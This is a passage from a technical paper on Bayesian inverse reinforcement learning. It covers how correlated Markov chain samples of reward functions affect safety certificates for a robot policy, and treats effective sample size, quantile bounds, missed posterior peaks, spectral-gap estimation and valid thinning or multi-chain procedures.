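Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, still assume independence. They justify it either by thinning until the autocorrelation is negligible or by running a separate chain for each scenario. But they no longer rely on a theorem for optimised solutions, because their earlier method was conservative and slow. The new method first computes the control inputs and then validates them on scenarios set aside earlier. Because the inputs are fixed before validation begins, engineers who know the chain's spectral gap could replace the independence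 assumption with a fixed-policy bound for correlated draws. If the same chain produces both sets of scenarios, separating them by *a* steps adds only a single D(*a*) to the failure probability.

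## Measuring effective sample size and using it in a quantile bound

Engineers who run a chain rarely know its spectral gap or mixing coefficient, but they can estimate how strongly its draws are correlated. They usually summarise that correlation as an effective sample size, and often put this number into a formula for independent draws. This works well for averages, but a bound on the worst few per cent of losses can be too cautious or too lenient, depending largely on which quantity the engineers measured.

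### Autocorrelation time

Let f be any number computed from a reward function, such as one of its weights or the policy's loss under it. The average of f over N independent draws has variance Var(f)/N. In a chain, the covariances between draws add to this. If r_t is the correlation between values of f that are t steps apart, the variance over a long run is approximately

Var(f) × A/N, where A = 1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

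A is the autocorrelation time of f, and N/A is its effective sample size. For the refresh chain with ρ = 0.9, r_t is 0.9ᵗ for every f, so A = 1 + 2 × 9 = 19.

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, warn that the term "effective sample size" can mislead. A chain with an effective sample size of 100 is as informative as 100 independent draws for estimating the average of f, but it can be equivalent to many more or many fewer draws for estimating something else.

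### Estimating it from a run

Adding up all the autocorrelations measured in a run does not work, because at long lags they are mostly noise. Vehtari and colleagues stop the sum with a rule that Geyer proposed in 1992. The program adds the autocorrelations in pairs, r₀ + r₁, then r₂ + r₃, and so on. For a reversible chain, r_t is a weighted sum of the t-th powers of the eigenvalues λ, and λ²ˢ + λ²ˢ⁺¹ = λ²ˢ(1+λ) is never negative. A pair with a negative estimate is therefore mostly noise, and the program stops there. The true pairs also shrink as the lag grows, so the program lowers any estimate larger than an earlier one. It then doubles the sum of the pairs and subtracts 1 to estimate A. For the refresh chain, the exact pairs are 1.9, 1.54, 1.25 and so on, which add up to 10 and give A = 19 again.

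Another method, batch means, avoids estimating autocorrelations. The program cuts the run into consecutive batches, averages f within each batch, and multiplies the variance of those averages by the batch length to estimate Var(f) × A. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantiles* (Doss, Flegal and colleagues, 2012) uses batches of about √N draws.

That batch length can be too short for a slow chain. Brown and Niekum's sampler took 9,900 steps after burn-in, which would make 100 batches of 99 steps. Suppose the autocorrelation at lag t is 0.99ᵗ. The true A is 199, but the method gives about 72 on average because neighbouring batches are strongly correlated. The engineers would report an effective sample size near 138 when it is about 50. Batches need to be several times longer than the autocorrelation time, which the engineers can check by doubling the batch length and seeing whether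 the estimate of A grows.

Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and combining them. Their estimate of effective sample size includes the variance between the chains, so it falls when the chains disagree. They also recommend a total effective sample size above 400 before relying on the estimated variances and autocorrelations, a threshold they chose from experience and simulations.

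### Different quantities from the same run

The refresh chain is unusual because it has the same autocorrelation time for every quantity. An example without this property is a chain that moves between two regions, a violating set with a posterior probability of 5% and the safe set. At each step, it draws an independent sample from its current region with probability 0.98 and from the whole posterior with probability 0.02. In this example, the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the violating set contains those above 0.95.

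For this two-region chain, only differences between the regions persist from one step to the next. If a share s of a quantity's variance lies between the regions, its autocorrelation after t steps is s × 0.98ᵗ, and A = 1 + 98s. A run of 10,000 draws then has these effective sample sizes:

| Quantity | Autocorrelation time | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| A reward weight unrelated to the loss | 1 | 10,000 |
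| Whether the loss exceeds its median | 6.2 | 1,620 |
| The loss | 15 | 668 |
| Amount by which the loss exceeds 0.95, or zero | 74 | 136 |
| Whether the loss exceeds 0.95 | 99 | 101 |

A certificate depends on the effective sample size in the last row, which is for the violation indicator (1 if the loss exceeds the bound and 0 otherwise). An engineer who checked only the reward weight would overestimate this effective sample size by a factor of 99, and one who checked only the loss would overestimate it by a factor of more than six.

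Vehtari and colleagues propose the tail effective sample size to catch this kind of problem. They replace each draw of a quantity with one if it is below the sampled 5% quantile and zero otherwise, then compute the effective sample size of the resulting sequence. They do the same for the 95% quantile and report the smaller of the two values, which is about 101 for the loss in the two-region chain. Their standard measure, the bulk effective sample size, mainly describes the middle of the distribution.

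Sampling software usually reports both numbers for each model parameter, here each reward weight. The engineers should compute the tail version for the loss of the policy they want to certify. If they want a violation probability of at most 1%, they should also replace the 95% quantile with the 99% quantile, because the rarest violations may persist longer than the rest.

Even with better proposals, the effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. Vehtari and colleagues note that Hamiltonian samplers can have an effective sample size larger than the number of draws, because successive draws tend to fall on opposite sides of the average and their errors cancel. They found that this advantage is unlikely to hold for both the average and the tail quantiles.

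### Estimating a quantile from a chain

The estimate of a quantile is an order statistic, not an average, so it needs its own theory. Doss and colleagues prove that for a long run, the sampled q-quantile of the loss is approximately normally distributed around the true one, with variance

q(1−q) × A/(N d²)

Here d is the probability density of the loss at the quantile, and A is the autocorrelation time of the indicator that the loss is at or below the quantile. Swapping an indicator's zeros and ones doesn't change its autocorrelations, so the violation indicator at the same threshold has the same A. The quantile therefore has the same effective sample size as the indicator. Vehtari and colleagues print a similar formula without the square on d, but reach the same conclusion about effective sample size.

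The theorem requires the chain to approach the posterior at a sufficiently fast polynomial rate, a weaker condition than the corresponding theorem for averages needs. But it only describes the limit as the run grows. Doss and colleagues tested nominal 95% confidence intervals on a Metropolis sampler for three bell-shaped distributions with tails of different weight, repeating each experiment 10,000 times. With runs of roughly 1,800 to 2,800 draws, the batch-means intervals for the 0.95 quantile contained the true value only 90% to 91% of the time. With runs four times as long, coverage rose to about 93%. Coverage for the median was closer to 95% at both lengths.

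Doss and colleagues also prove a bound for finite runs, which applies if every step has a known minimum probability of drawing afresh from a fixed distribution. In their example that probability is 0.96, so the draws are almost independent. The bound requires 4,700 draws to estimate a median to within 0.1 with about 90% confidence. But in 500 simulated runs of 1,000 draws each, only 1.8% of the estimates were off by more than 0.1. Engineers could not easily calculate a comparable probability for a reward sampler that takes small steps.

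Raftery and Lewis published a rule in 1992 for choosing the run length in advance. The user picks a quantile q, an error r in its probability, and a confidence p. *Convergence diagnostics* gives the number of draws needed if they were independent:

S_min = z² q(1−q)/r²

where z is the (p+1)/2 quantile of the standard normal distribution. To estimate the 0.95 quantile to within 0.01 in probability, with 95% confidence, S_min is about 1,825. Brown and Niekum's 495 draws would give an error of 0.019 even if they were independent.

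For correlated draws, the rule uses a short pilot run. It records whether each draw is below the quantile, thins this series until it resembles a two-state Markov chain, and estimates the chance of switching in each direction. If these chances are a and b, the autocorrelation time is (2−a−b)/(a+b), and the required run length is S_min times the autocorrelation time times the thinning interval, plus a burn-in. R Documentation's *Raftery and Lewis's diagnostic* describes a program that applies this method separately to each variable in each chain. The dependence factor is the total run length divided by S_min, and *Raftery.Diagnostic* describes values above 5 as worrisome. For the refresh chain with ρ = 0.9, the factor is about 19 and the run length is about 34,700 draws.

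The two-state model fits the refresh chain exactly, but it can fit a slow random walk very badly. One example is the walk along 100 equally probable reward functions, with violations at the last five. The walk enters the violating set with probability 0.0053 per step from the safe set and leaves it with probability 0.1 per step. From these probabilities, the formula gives an autocorrelation time of 18, but the true value is 633. The estimate is too low because the model does not account for position, and a walk that has just left the violating set is still next to it and will probably return. Thinning the series first reduces this error, but a short pilot run may not show how much thinning is needed. Doss and colleagues also object that the rule does not estimate the error of the final result.

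### Brown and Niekum's bound reworked

Brown and Niekum treated their 495 kept draws, taken 20 steps apart, as independent. For a 95% upper bound on the 0.95 quantile of the loss, their formula selects the 478th smallest loss. The formula subtracts ½ but should add it, which gives the 479th and matches the exact binomial sum.

Trinh and colleagues state the binomial rule correctly but make a similar mistake in applying it. They use the inverse of the binomial distribution function as the index, which is one less than the rule requires. They also count all their Markov chain draws as independent.

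To allow for correlation, the engineers can keep the formula and multiply the binomial variance by the autocorrelation time of the violation indicator:

j = ⌈Nα + z√(A N α(1−α)) + ½⌉

with z = 1.645. Alternatively, they can apply the exact rule to an imaginary sample of N/A independent draws, see what share of the worst losses it allows them to ignore, and ignore the same share of the real ones. With N = 495 and α = 0.95:

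| Effective sample size | Formula with −½ | Formula with +½ | Exact rule, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 495 | 478th | 479th | 479th |
| 100 | 488th | 489th | 491st |
| 50 | 495th (largest) | None | None |

At an effective sample size of 100, the engineers would have to move the bound up at least ten places, to one of the seven largest losses. At 50, by this reckoning, the sample can't support a 95% bound, because the largest of 50 independent losses exceeds the 0.95 quantile only 92.3% of the time. The formula with the wrong sign still returns the largest loss in this case.

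If the one-step autocorrelation were 0.99, the autocorrelation after 20 steps would be 0.99²⁰, or 0.82. The kept draws would then have an autocorrelation time of (1+0.82)/(1−0.82), or about 10, and an effective sample size of about 50. All 9,900 draws would also have an effective sample size of about 50, so thinning would have lost almost no information, but the kept draws would still be correlated.

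The value of 0.99 is an assumption, because Brown and Niekum report no autocorrelations. It is plausible for the poorly determined weights. If one proposal typically changes a weight by 0.026, and the demonstrations leave the weight as uncertain as the uniform prior did, its one-step autocorrelation is about 0.987 even when the program accepts every proposal. Rejections bring the autocorrelation closer to 1. The violation indicator's autocorrelation could be higher or lower, and measuring it would require the original chains.

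Brown and Niekum also report 95% bounds on the 0.99 quantile, which require at least 299 independent draws. If all 495 draws were independent, the second-largest loss would be a valid bound. But if the autocorrelation decays geometrically and its one-step value is above about 0.93, the effective sample size is below 299, and the shortcut gives no bound.

Vehtari and colleagues instead use the effective sample size to build an error interval for a quantile estimate. They take the interval from a beta distribution with parameters Sα+1 and S(1−α)+1, where S is the indicator's effective sample size, and convert its ends into order statistics. The interval is a convenient default for showing how precise an estimate is, but its upper end is a poor safety bound. With S = 100, the upper end of the 90% interval is the 483rd smallest of the 495 losses. For 100 independent draws, it is the 98th smallest,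 which exceeds the true 0.95 quantile only 88% of the time instead of 95%.

### When the shortcut is too cautious or too lenient

The effective sample size matches the chain to independent samples only in the variance of an average. In a long enough run, the number of violations is approximately normal, so its mean and variance determine its distribution, and the shortcut is accurate for ordinary values of δ. But at ε = 0.05, an effective sample size of 59 gives only about three expected violations, which is far too few for a normal approximation.

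For the refresh chain with ρ = 0.9, the shortcut overstates the number of draws needed. It multiplies 59 by 19 to get 1,121, but the exact calculation gives 589. The autocorrelation time reflects variation in how many times each violation repeats, and that variation doesn't affect the chance of seeing no violations.

The same difference would change the result for Brown and Niekum's sample if their chain behaved like a refresh chain with ρ = 0.99. The 495 kept draws would contain about 91 fresh ones on average, and the largest loss would be a valid bound with 99% confidence. The shortcut would give a confidence of 92%, and the bound would be rejected. However, their sampler moves in small steps, so this calculation does not show that their bound is valid.

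The shortcut gives too few draws when the engineers measure a quantity that mixes faster than the violation indicator. In the two-region chain, they need 2,944 draws to reduce the chance of missing the violating set to 5%. If they use the autocorrelation time of the loss, they stop after about 885 draws and have a 39% chance of missing it. If they use that of the unrelated weight, they stop after 59 draws, with a 90% chance of a miss. The indicator's own autocorrelation time gives 5,841 draws, again about twice as many as necessary.

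Suppose the engineers did know the indicator's autocorrelation time A. For a reversible chain that starts from the posterior, it is possible to bound how lenient the shortcut could be:

1. **Bound the average wait.** Let T be the average number of steps before the first violation, and let H(R) be the same average when the chain starts at R. Write v for the violation indicator minus ε. For a reversible chain, ε(1−ε)(A+1)/2 is the largest value that 2⟨v, h⟩ − ⟨h, (I−K)h⟩ can take for any function h. Choosing h = −εH gives the value ε²T, so T is at most (1−ε)(A+1)/(2ε).
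2. **Bound the chance of a long wait.** The chance that N draws are all safe is a weighted sum of terms λ^(N−1), and T is the sum of 1/(1−λ) with the same weights. Since λ^(N−1)(1−λ) is never more than about 1/(eN), where e is 2.718, the chance is at most about T/(eN).

With ε = δ = 0.05, about 70(A+1) draws are therefore always enough. The shortcut uses 59A draws, which is at most slightly too few if A is correct.

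This reassurance does not extend to small δ. With δ = 0.001, the shortcut uses 135A draws, but the bound requires about 3,500(A+1). Some chains do need far more draws than the shortcut uses. Suppose 7% of the posterior lies in a safe region that the chain leaves once in 10,000 steps on average, and that the chain draws almost independently outside that region. The indicator's autocorrelation time is then about 75, so the shortcut stops after roughly 10,100 draws. The chance that a policy with a violation probability of 5% passes on all of them is about 2.6%, or 26 times the claimed δ.

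The right A is also hardest to measure when every draw is safe, which is when the engineers most want to use it, because the violation indicator is then always zero and has no measurable autocorrelation. They can lower the threshold until some draws exceed it, for example to the sampled 0.95 quantile of the loss, but losses above the original bound may persist for longer. Even then, only about 25 of Brown and Niekum's 495 losses lie above the sampled 0.95 quantile, and in the refresh chain with ρ = 0.99 these would come from only four or five separate visits. No estimate from the run can account for a part of the posterior that the chain never visited.

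The shortcut is therefore useful for rejecting a sample. If the indicator's effective sample size is below 59, the engineers should keep sampling before they claim a certificate at ε = δ = 0.05, but a value of 59 or more does not establish the certificate.

### Averages and BROIL

Effective sample size suits averages better because it measures what determines their precision. *Analyzing MCMC Output* (2019) explains that the error of an average over a chain is often approximately normal, although checking the conditions for a particular sampler takes theoretical work. In the two-region chain, the average loss over 10,000 draws has a standard error of 0.289/√668, or 0.011, whereas treating the draws as independent would give 0.003.

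Errors in A also matter less for an average than for the shortcut used when a run has no violations. If the engineers estimate A at half its true value, the error bar on the average is too short by a factor of 1.4. In the shortcut, the same mistake means the true effective sample size is half of what they calculated, which raises the chance of a miss from 5% to 22%.

BROIL's objective combines the average return with CVaR, the average return in the worst 5% of cases. For a given policy and a given cut-off σ, each sampled reward contributes

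λψ + (1−λ)[σ − max(0, σ−ψ)/(1−α)]

where ψ is the policy's return under that reward and λ is the weight on the average return. The objective is the average of these contributions. The planner chooses σ to maximise it, so a small error in σ has almost no effect, and in a long run the engineers can treat σ as fixed. They can then compute the effective sample size of the contributions and report a standard error for the objective.

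The effective sample size of the average return should not be used for the CVaR term, because that term depends only on the returns below σ, so its effective sample size depends on how well the chain mixes in the tail. In the two-region chain, if returns are the negative of the losses, the effective sample size is 668 for the average return but 136 for the CVaR term. With λ = 0, an error bar based on the average return would be too short by a factor of about 2.2.

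This standard error also assumes that the policy was chosen before sampling. Correcting for autocorrelation does not remove the optimistic bias in BROIL's estimate, but the engineers can remove it by holding the policy and σ fixed and computing the average contribution on a new run of the chain.

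## Chains that miss part of the reward posterior

An effective sample size describes only the region the chain has visited. If the posterior has two separate peaks (modes) and the chain stays on one, every estimate from the run can seem reliable even though the certificate is badly wrong.

### How a reward posterior gets two peaks

Suppose the hospital also owns two hoists. The fixed hoist has a motion count of 0.5 and a pressure count of 0.5, so its return is −0.5 for every m. The adjustable hoist has two settings. The first has a motion count of 2 and no pressure, so its return is −2m. The second has a pressure count of 2 and no motion, so its return is −2(1−m). The first setting beats the fixed hoist only if m is below 0.25, and the second only if m is above 0.75.

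The engineers see a nurse fetch the adjustable hoist, but the recording stops before she chooses a setting. They learn that she cares much more about one feature than the other, but not which one. Under the softmax model, she is e^(β/2) times as likely to fetch this hoist at m = 0 or m = 1 as at m = 0.5. The posterior therefore has a peak at each end, and a chain that moves in steps of 0.01 has to cross the low-probability region between them to sample both.

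| β | Peak height relative to the valley | Average steps from m = 0 to m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 10,400 |
| 10 | 148 | 89,000 |
| 25 | 270,000 | 70 million |

These figures assume a uniform prior and a single observed choice. Two such choices would square the ratios in the middle column. The lowest earlier setting that Brown and Niekum mention for expert demonstrations is β = 25.

The two peaks also differ in which policies are safe. A robot that always uses the motion setting has no loss at m = 0 and a loss of 2 at m = 1.

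The peaks exist because the demonstration leaves out a state. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a reward function makes a complete policy optimal exactly when it satisfies a set of linear inequalities. These reward functions form a convex region, so the average of any two of them also explains the policy. Within that region the Q-values are linear in the reward, so the softmax log likelihood is concave and cannot have two separate peaks. If the demonstrations leave some states out, each way of acting in those states has its own region, and the regions can be far apart.

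### Flat directions and normalised weights

A chain can also explore a single peak slowly. If the demonstrations never involve a feature, its weight stays as uncertain as it was under the prior. Suppose the data determine one weight to within 0.01 and leave another uncertain over a range of 0.3. A sampler that uses the same step size for both has to take steps of about 0.01, or it will reject most of its proposals. A random walk needs roughly 900 steps of that size to cross the wider range.

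The plausible values of one reward can also depend on the values of others. In the nine-state grid of Bajgar and colleagues, the expert might walk to the goal because the goal is rewarding, or because the other squares are unpleasant and reaching the goal ends the episode. Both positive and mildly negative rewards at the goal fit the data, but a negative one fits only if other rewards are negative too. PolicyWalk changes one reward at a time, so it can move through such combinations only in small steps.

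Normalising the weights removes one flat direction, their overall scale, but it can also remove a route between peaks. With unnormalised weights, the hoist chain could shrink both weights to zero and then grow them again in different proportions. At β = 10, the probability of the nurse's choice would fall from 0.99 to 0.5 on this route. With normalised weights, the chain has to pass through m = 0.5, where that probability is 0.007. With many features, the region near zero is a very small part of the space, so an unnormalised chain might rarely find the route through it.

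### Evidence from published samplers

Ramachandran and Amir call the reward posterior "typically multimodal" but give no measurements. Their example has three kinds of reward that explain one policy, but any average of the three would explain it as well, so they need not be separate peaks. In a 16-state problem, they made one scatter plot of sampled rewards for two states and another of randomly generated rewards that had led to the same expert behaviour, and the two plots looked very similar. The agreement between PolicyWalk and ValueWalk on nine states is further evidence that chains can cover the posterior in small problems.

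Further evidence of slow mixing comes from Choi and Kim, who found that on a 24 × 24 grid the Markov chain sampler needed far more iterations to converge than their gradient search for the single most probable reward. The difference in computing time grew when they increased the number of weights from 36 to 144, and they list no sampler results for 576 or 1,024 weights. However, finding one peak is easier than sampling a whole distribution. *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* (Michini and How, 2012) reports substantially faster convergence from a modified algorithm, which, according to Bajgar and colleagues, concentrates on states close to the demonstrations. This is risky for a certificate, because the rewards of distant states can be the ones that make a policy fail.

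*Bayesian learning of noisy Markov decision processes* (Singh, Chopin and Whiteley, 2012) contains the clearest failure. They sampled the optimal value of each state, from which the reward follows, in a problem with seven states, three actions and 50 observed decisions. Their basic sampler alternated between drawing the demonstrator's noisy valuations of the actions and drawing the state values. In the second half of its run, the value of the seventh state averaged −3.56. Three versions of an improved sampler agreed on about −8.4, although they started much further from that value than the basic sampler did.

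The improved sampler adds a step that shifts or rescales all the noisy valuations together. The likelihood does not change when every state value shifts by the same amount, or when the values and the noise grow in proportion, and the basic sampler moved too slowly along these directions. Singh and colleagues do not attribute this failure to mix to separate peaks. None of these papers counts the peaks of a reward posterior, so they provide little evidence that it is multimodal.

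Theory also gives little assurance that a chain will cover the whole posterior. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) note another limitation of Ramachandran and Amir's rapid-mixing theorem, which is that its bounds "do not hold at all in the infinite case".

### Missing a tenth of the posterior

Suppose the posterior has two peaks, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, as the hoist posterior would if the prior favoured m below 0.5 by nine to one. The policy is unsafe only on the smaller peak, so its violation probability is 10%. At each step, the chain leaves the larger peak with probability 0.0001 and the smaller one with probability 0.0009. Within each peak, its draws are almost independent.

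If the first draw follows the posterior, a run of N steps misses the smaller peak with probability

0.9 × 0.9999^(N−1)

This is 33% for 10,000 steps, about the length of Brown and Niekum's run. The engineers need about 28,900 steps to bring it down to 5%, but 29 independent draws would be enough.

In a run that misses the smaller peak, the effective sample size is close to 10,000 for every reward weight and for the loss. An engineer who trusted that figure would claim, with 95% confidence, that the violation probability is below 0.03%. The true value is more than 300 times that limit. The autocorrelation time for estimating the probability of the smaller peak is 1,999, so 10,000 steps are equivalent to about five independent draws. The engineers cannot measure this autocorrelation time from a run that never leaves the larger peak.

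Runs that reach the smaller peak also estimate its size poorly. Each visit lasts about 1,100 steps, and 10,000-step runs that include a visit spend 15% of their steps there on average.

### What the diagnostics detect

A trace plot shows a quantity at each step of the chain. It can reveal a drift away from the starting point or a jump between two levels. Singh and colleagues used one to show that their basic sampler had not settled. But in the two-peak example, the trace of a run that stays on the larger peak looks like steady noise.

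The acceptance rate shows whether the step size suits the part of the posterior the chain is in. A very low rate means the chain rarely moves, and a rate near 1 often means its steps are tiny. When the posterior has two peaks, a chain can stay on either one and still have a rate of 0.4, the same as the BROIL chain's.

For long chains, R̂ is approximately √(1 + B/W), where W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance between the chains' averages. Split R̂ treats each half of a chain as a separate chain, so it also rises when a chain's first half differs from its second. Vehtari and colleagues replace the draws with scores based on their ranks, so that a few extreme values can't hide a difference between chains. They repeat the calculation with distances from the median to catch chains that have the same centre but different spreads. They recommend using the draws only if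 R̂ is below 1.01.

Suppose one of four chains stays on the smaller peak and the other three stay on the larger. If the average loss differs between the peaks by two within-peak standard deviations, split R̂ for the loss is about 1.36, which clearly indicates a problem. For a reward weight that differs by only 0.2 standard deviations, split R̂ is about 1.004, which passes the check. The engineers should compute R̂ for the loss of the policy they want to certify as well as for the weights.

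R̂ can give this warning only if some chain reaches the smaller peak, which depends on where the chains start. If four chains of 2,500 steps all start on the larger peak, there is a 37% chance that none of them leaves it. Drawing the starting points from the prior helps if many of them lead to the smaller peak. If half do, the chance that all four chains miss it falls to 2.3%, but if only 5% do, the chance is still 30%.

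Pooling draws from chains that disagree can give the peaks the wrong weights. With one chain in four on the smaller peak, 25% of the pooled draws would come from a region with a posterior probability of 10%. The pooled shares depend on where the chains started until the chains have moved between the peaks many times.

No test based only on the draws can rule out a missing peak. In this example, the chance of leaving the larger peak is the same everywhere on it, so a run that stays there has the same distribution of draws as a run from a posterior with only that peak. A test that passes 95% of the runs from the single-peak posterior must therefore also pass at least 31% of the 10,000-step runs from the two-peak posterior. A stricter test would lower that minimum only by rejecting more runs from the single-peak posterior.

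### Estimating the spectral gap from one run

The miss bound for a fixed policy needs a lower limit on the spectral gap g, which can be estimated with a stated confidence for chains with finitely many states. Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, gave the first procedure that computes a confidence interval for the mixing time from one run, without prior knowledge of the chain's parameters. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) extended the work under the same title and noted that earlier diagnostic methods generally have only asymptotic guarantees, which do not cover a run of any particular length.

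Their basic estimator counts how often the chain moves between each pair of states, builds a symmetric matrix from the counts, and computes its eigenvalues. When the gap g is small, even a small error in an eigenvalue is large relative to g. The improved version therefore uses every second draw, then every fourth, and so on, until the thinned chain's estimated gap exceeds 0.31. It then converts that estimate into one for the original chain.

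The number of steps needed to estimate the gap g depends on π⋆, the probability of the rarest state. Up to logarithmic factors, about 1/(π⋆g) steps are enough to estimate g to within a constant factor. Hsu and colleagues also prove that some chains need at least on the order of 1/π⋆ steps, even with only two states. For any estimator and any run of at most 1/(4π⋆) steps, there is a two-state chain with a gap of at least ½ that the estimator gets wrong by at least ⅛ with probability at least ⅜. The gap depends on how long the chain stays in each state, and a run that never visits a state provides no information about how long the chain would stay there.

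On a grid of a million reward functions, π⋆ is at most one in a million. With g = 0.001, as in the two-peak example, 1/(π⋆g) is at least a billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the engineers already knew g, certifying a fixed policy at ε = δ = 0.05 would take about 58,900 steps. Measuring the gap this way could therefore take about 17,000 times as many steps as the certification itself. A peaked posterior can make π⋆ even smaller on a small grid. The hoist grid has only 101 points, but with β = 25 the posterior probability of m = 0.5 is about seven in a hundred million. For a continuous posterior, π⋆ is zero and the method gives no bound.

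The error formula for the basic estimator also contains the unknown g and π⋆. Hsu and colleagues explain that this formula can never rule out a gap close to zero. Their confidence interval avoids this problem by estimating the transition probabilities out of each state, and the accuracy of those estimates depends only on how many times the chain has visited that state. The interval is valid for a run of any finite length, but it can become informative only after the chain has visited the rare states.

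Merging the grid points into a few groups would make every state common, but the sequence of groups is generally not a Markov chain, so the theorems would no longer apply. The engineers can restart their sampler from any reward function, which makes estimation easier than it is from a single run. Bhattacharya and Valiant asked in 2015 whether, with such restarts, a number of queries proportional to the number of states times the mixing time would be enough, apart from logarithmic factors. Hsu and colleagues show that it is enough when the long-run distribution is nearly uniform, but a peaked posterior is far from uniform. Even that many queries would take a lot of computation on a grid of a million reward functions. Hsu and colleagues also mention complexity results showing that many diagnostic problems are computationally hard for chains that a short program defines on an exponentially large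 space, as a reward sampler does.

Later work estimates other quantities. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) estimates Paulin's pseudo spectral gap, which also applies to non-reversible chains, and needs about the same amount of data. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (Wolfer, 2019) measures how quickly the distributions from different starting points approach each other, which gives intervals for the mixing time without using the spectrum.

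Wolfer and Alquier (2026), in *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time*, estimate the number of steps after which the mixing coefficient D(a) falls below a chosen level ξ, which is the number needed for thinning. Because D(a) averages over starting points, improbable rewards contribute little to it, and the required run length no longer depends on π⋆. For a chain on n states with ordinary mixing time t, a run of order t n²/ξ² is enough, up to logarithmic factors. The engineers do not know t, so they cannot use this formula to decide when to stop.

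The choice of ξ matters too. In the two-peak example, D(a) is about 0.18 after one step, because the chain is usually on the larger peak, which holds most of the posterior. With ξ at the customary ¼, the chain therefore counts as mixed after one step, although its ordinary mixing time is about 1,280 steps. Thinning to 286 draws with an added failure probability of 0.01 requires a ξ of at most 0.000035, which here means a spacing of about 8,500 steps. At that ξ, the factor 1/ξ² alone is about 800 million. Wolfer and Alquier warn that D(a) lacks the property needed to extrapolate from a looser level.

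### Samplers for separated peaks

Tempering makes it easier for a chain to cross the low-probability regions between peaks. The textbook section *Simulated Annealing* explains that a Metropolis sampler at temperature T accepts a move that lowers the log probability by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). Simulated annealing reduces T towards zero to find the highest peak, so its draws do not represent the posterior.

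Parallel tempering keeps the temperatures fixed and runs one copy of the chain at each. From time to time, the program proposes to swap the rewards of two copies at temperatures T₁ and T₂, whose log posterior probabilities are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. It accepts the swap with probability

min{1, exp[(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)]}

Under this rule, the draws at T = 1 still follow the posterior. For the hoist with β = 25, the valley at T = 25 is only 1.6 times lower than the peaks, so a copy at that temperature crosses it about as easily as the ordinary chain does at β = 1. Swaps can then pass the rewards it reaches down to T = 1, provided there are enough temperatures in between. Each copy needs its own planning at every step. The miss bound also has to use the spectral gap of the joint chain over all copies, because the draws at T = 1 are not a Markov chain by themselves. Bajgar and colleagues did not include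 parallel tempering in their comparison, so their timings do not show how well it works on reward posteriors.

They tested gradient-based proposals, which made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster on their largest grid. These proposals help a chain move along a wide or curved peak, but they do not remove the valley between peaks. A Hamiltonian sampler can cross a valley only if its random push gives it enough energy. In the hoist problem, about 0.16% of pushes from the top of a peak are strong enough at β = 10, and about six in ten million are at β = 25.

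Gradients can also help the engineers look for other peaks. Choi and Kim warn that their gradient search may stop at a local optimum, which is a drawback for finding the best reward but useful for finding other peaks. The engineers can run the search from many random starting points and start a chain at each distinct peak it finds. If they know where two peaks are, they can add a proposal that jumps between them. In the two-peak version of the hoist problem, the natural jump is from m to 1−m, which the program accepts with probability 1/9 from the larger peak and always from the smaller one. If the program proposes this jump at a tenth of its steps, it needs about 260 steps instead of 28,900 to reduce the chance of missing the smaller peak to 5%. The jump does not help the chain reach a third peak that the search did not find.

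*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) approximates the posterior with reward functions drawn independently from the prior, instead of running a chain. Independent draws cannot get stuck on one peak, but when the demonstrations are informative, most draws land where the posterior probability is very low. If the data narrow each of eight weights to a tenth of its prior range, only about one draw in 100 million lands in the narrowed region.

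## Procedures that give a valid bound from Markov chain samples

No procedure can certify anything about a peak that its chains can't reach, so all the methods below need an assumed limit on how slowly the chain mixes. With that limit, the engineers can thin one chain, run many separate chains, or test a finished policy on fresh draws. The computational requirements below are for the refresh chain with ρ = 0.9, eight features and ε = δ = 0.05.

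### One thinned chain

1. Run the chain for 98 steps and keep the draw it has reached.
2. Repeat from there until there are 286 kept draws.
3. Solve the linear program with these draws as scenarios and report t∗ as the loss bound.

At this spacing, the run takes about 28,000 steps and the failure probability is just under 0.06, as calculated earlier. With 294 draws, the failure probability falls below 0.05 and the run takes about 28,800 steps, including burn-in.

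The engineers need a trustworthy bound on the mixing coefficient at a spacing of 98, and they must not change the sampler's settings during the run. The steps must run one after another, so extra processors don't make the run faster.

### A separate chain for each draw

1. Draw 286 starting rewards independently from one distribution, such as the prior.
2. Run a chain from each for 44 steps, with its own random numbers, and keep only the last draw.
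3. Solve the linear program with the 286 last draws.

These draws are exactly independent and all follow the same distribution, that of the chain after 44 steps, which is close to the posterior but not equal to it. The scenario guarantee holds for any distribution, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* stresses, so with 95% confidence the policy's violation probability under the 44-step distribution is at most 5%.

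The total variation distance between the 44-step law and the posterior is at most 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 0.01. The probability of the violating set therefore differs between them by at most that much, whichever policy the planner chose. This means the violation probability under the posterior is at most 6%, and the chains take about 12,600 steps in total. To bring this bound back to 5%, the engineers can run 358 chains, which lowers the bound under the 44-step law to 4% and takes about 15,800 steps.

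The chains can be much shorter than the spacing between kept draws in the thinned chain, because the mixing error adds to ε only once in this argument, whereas with thinning it adds to δ once for every kept draw.

The saving depends on all the chains having the same starting distribution. If the engineers have found several peaks and start a fixed number of chains on each, the last draws are independent but not identically distributed. The engineers then have to add up 286 distances, so each chain needs 98 steps again. They can avoid this by choosing a peak at random for each chain.

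Keeping one draw from each chain also wastes most of the computation. The block method used for thinned chains works here too. The engineers run 19 separate chains for 44 steps each, then keep the next 200 draws from each chain as one scenario, for a total of about 4,600 steps. However, they now need a lower limit on the spectral gap as well as a bound on the distance to the posterior.

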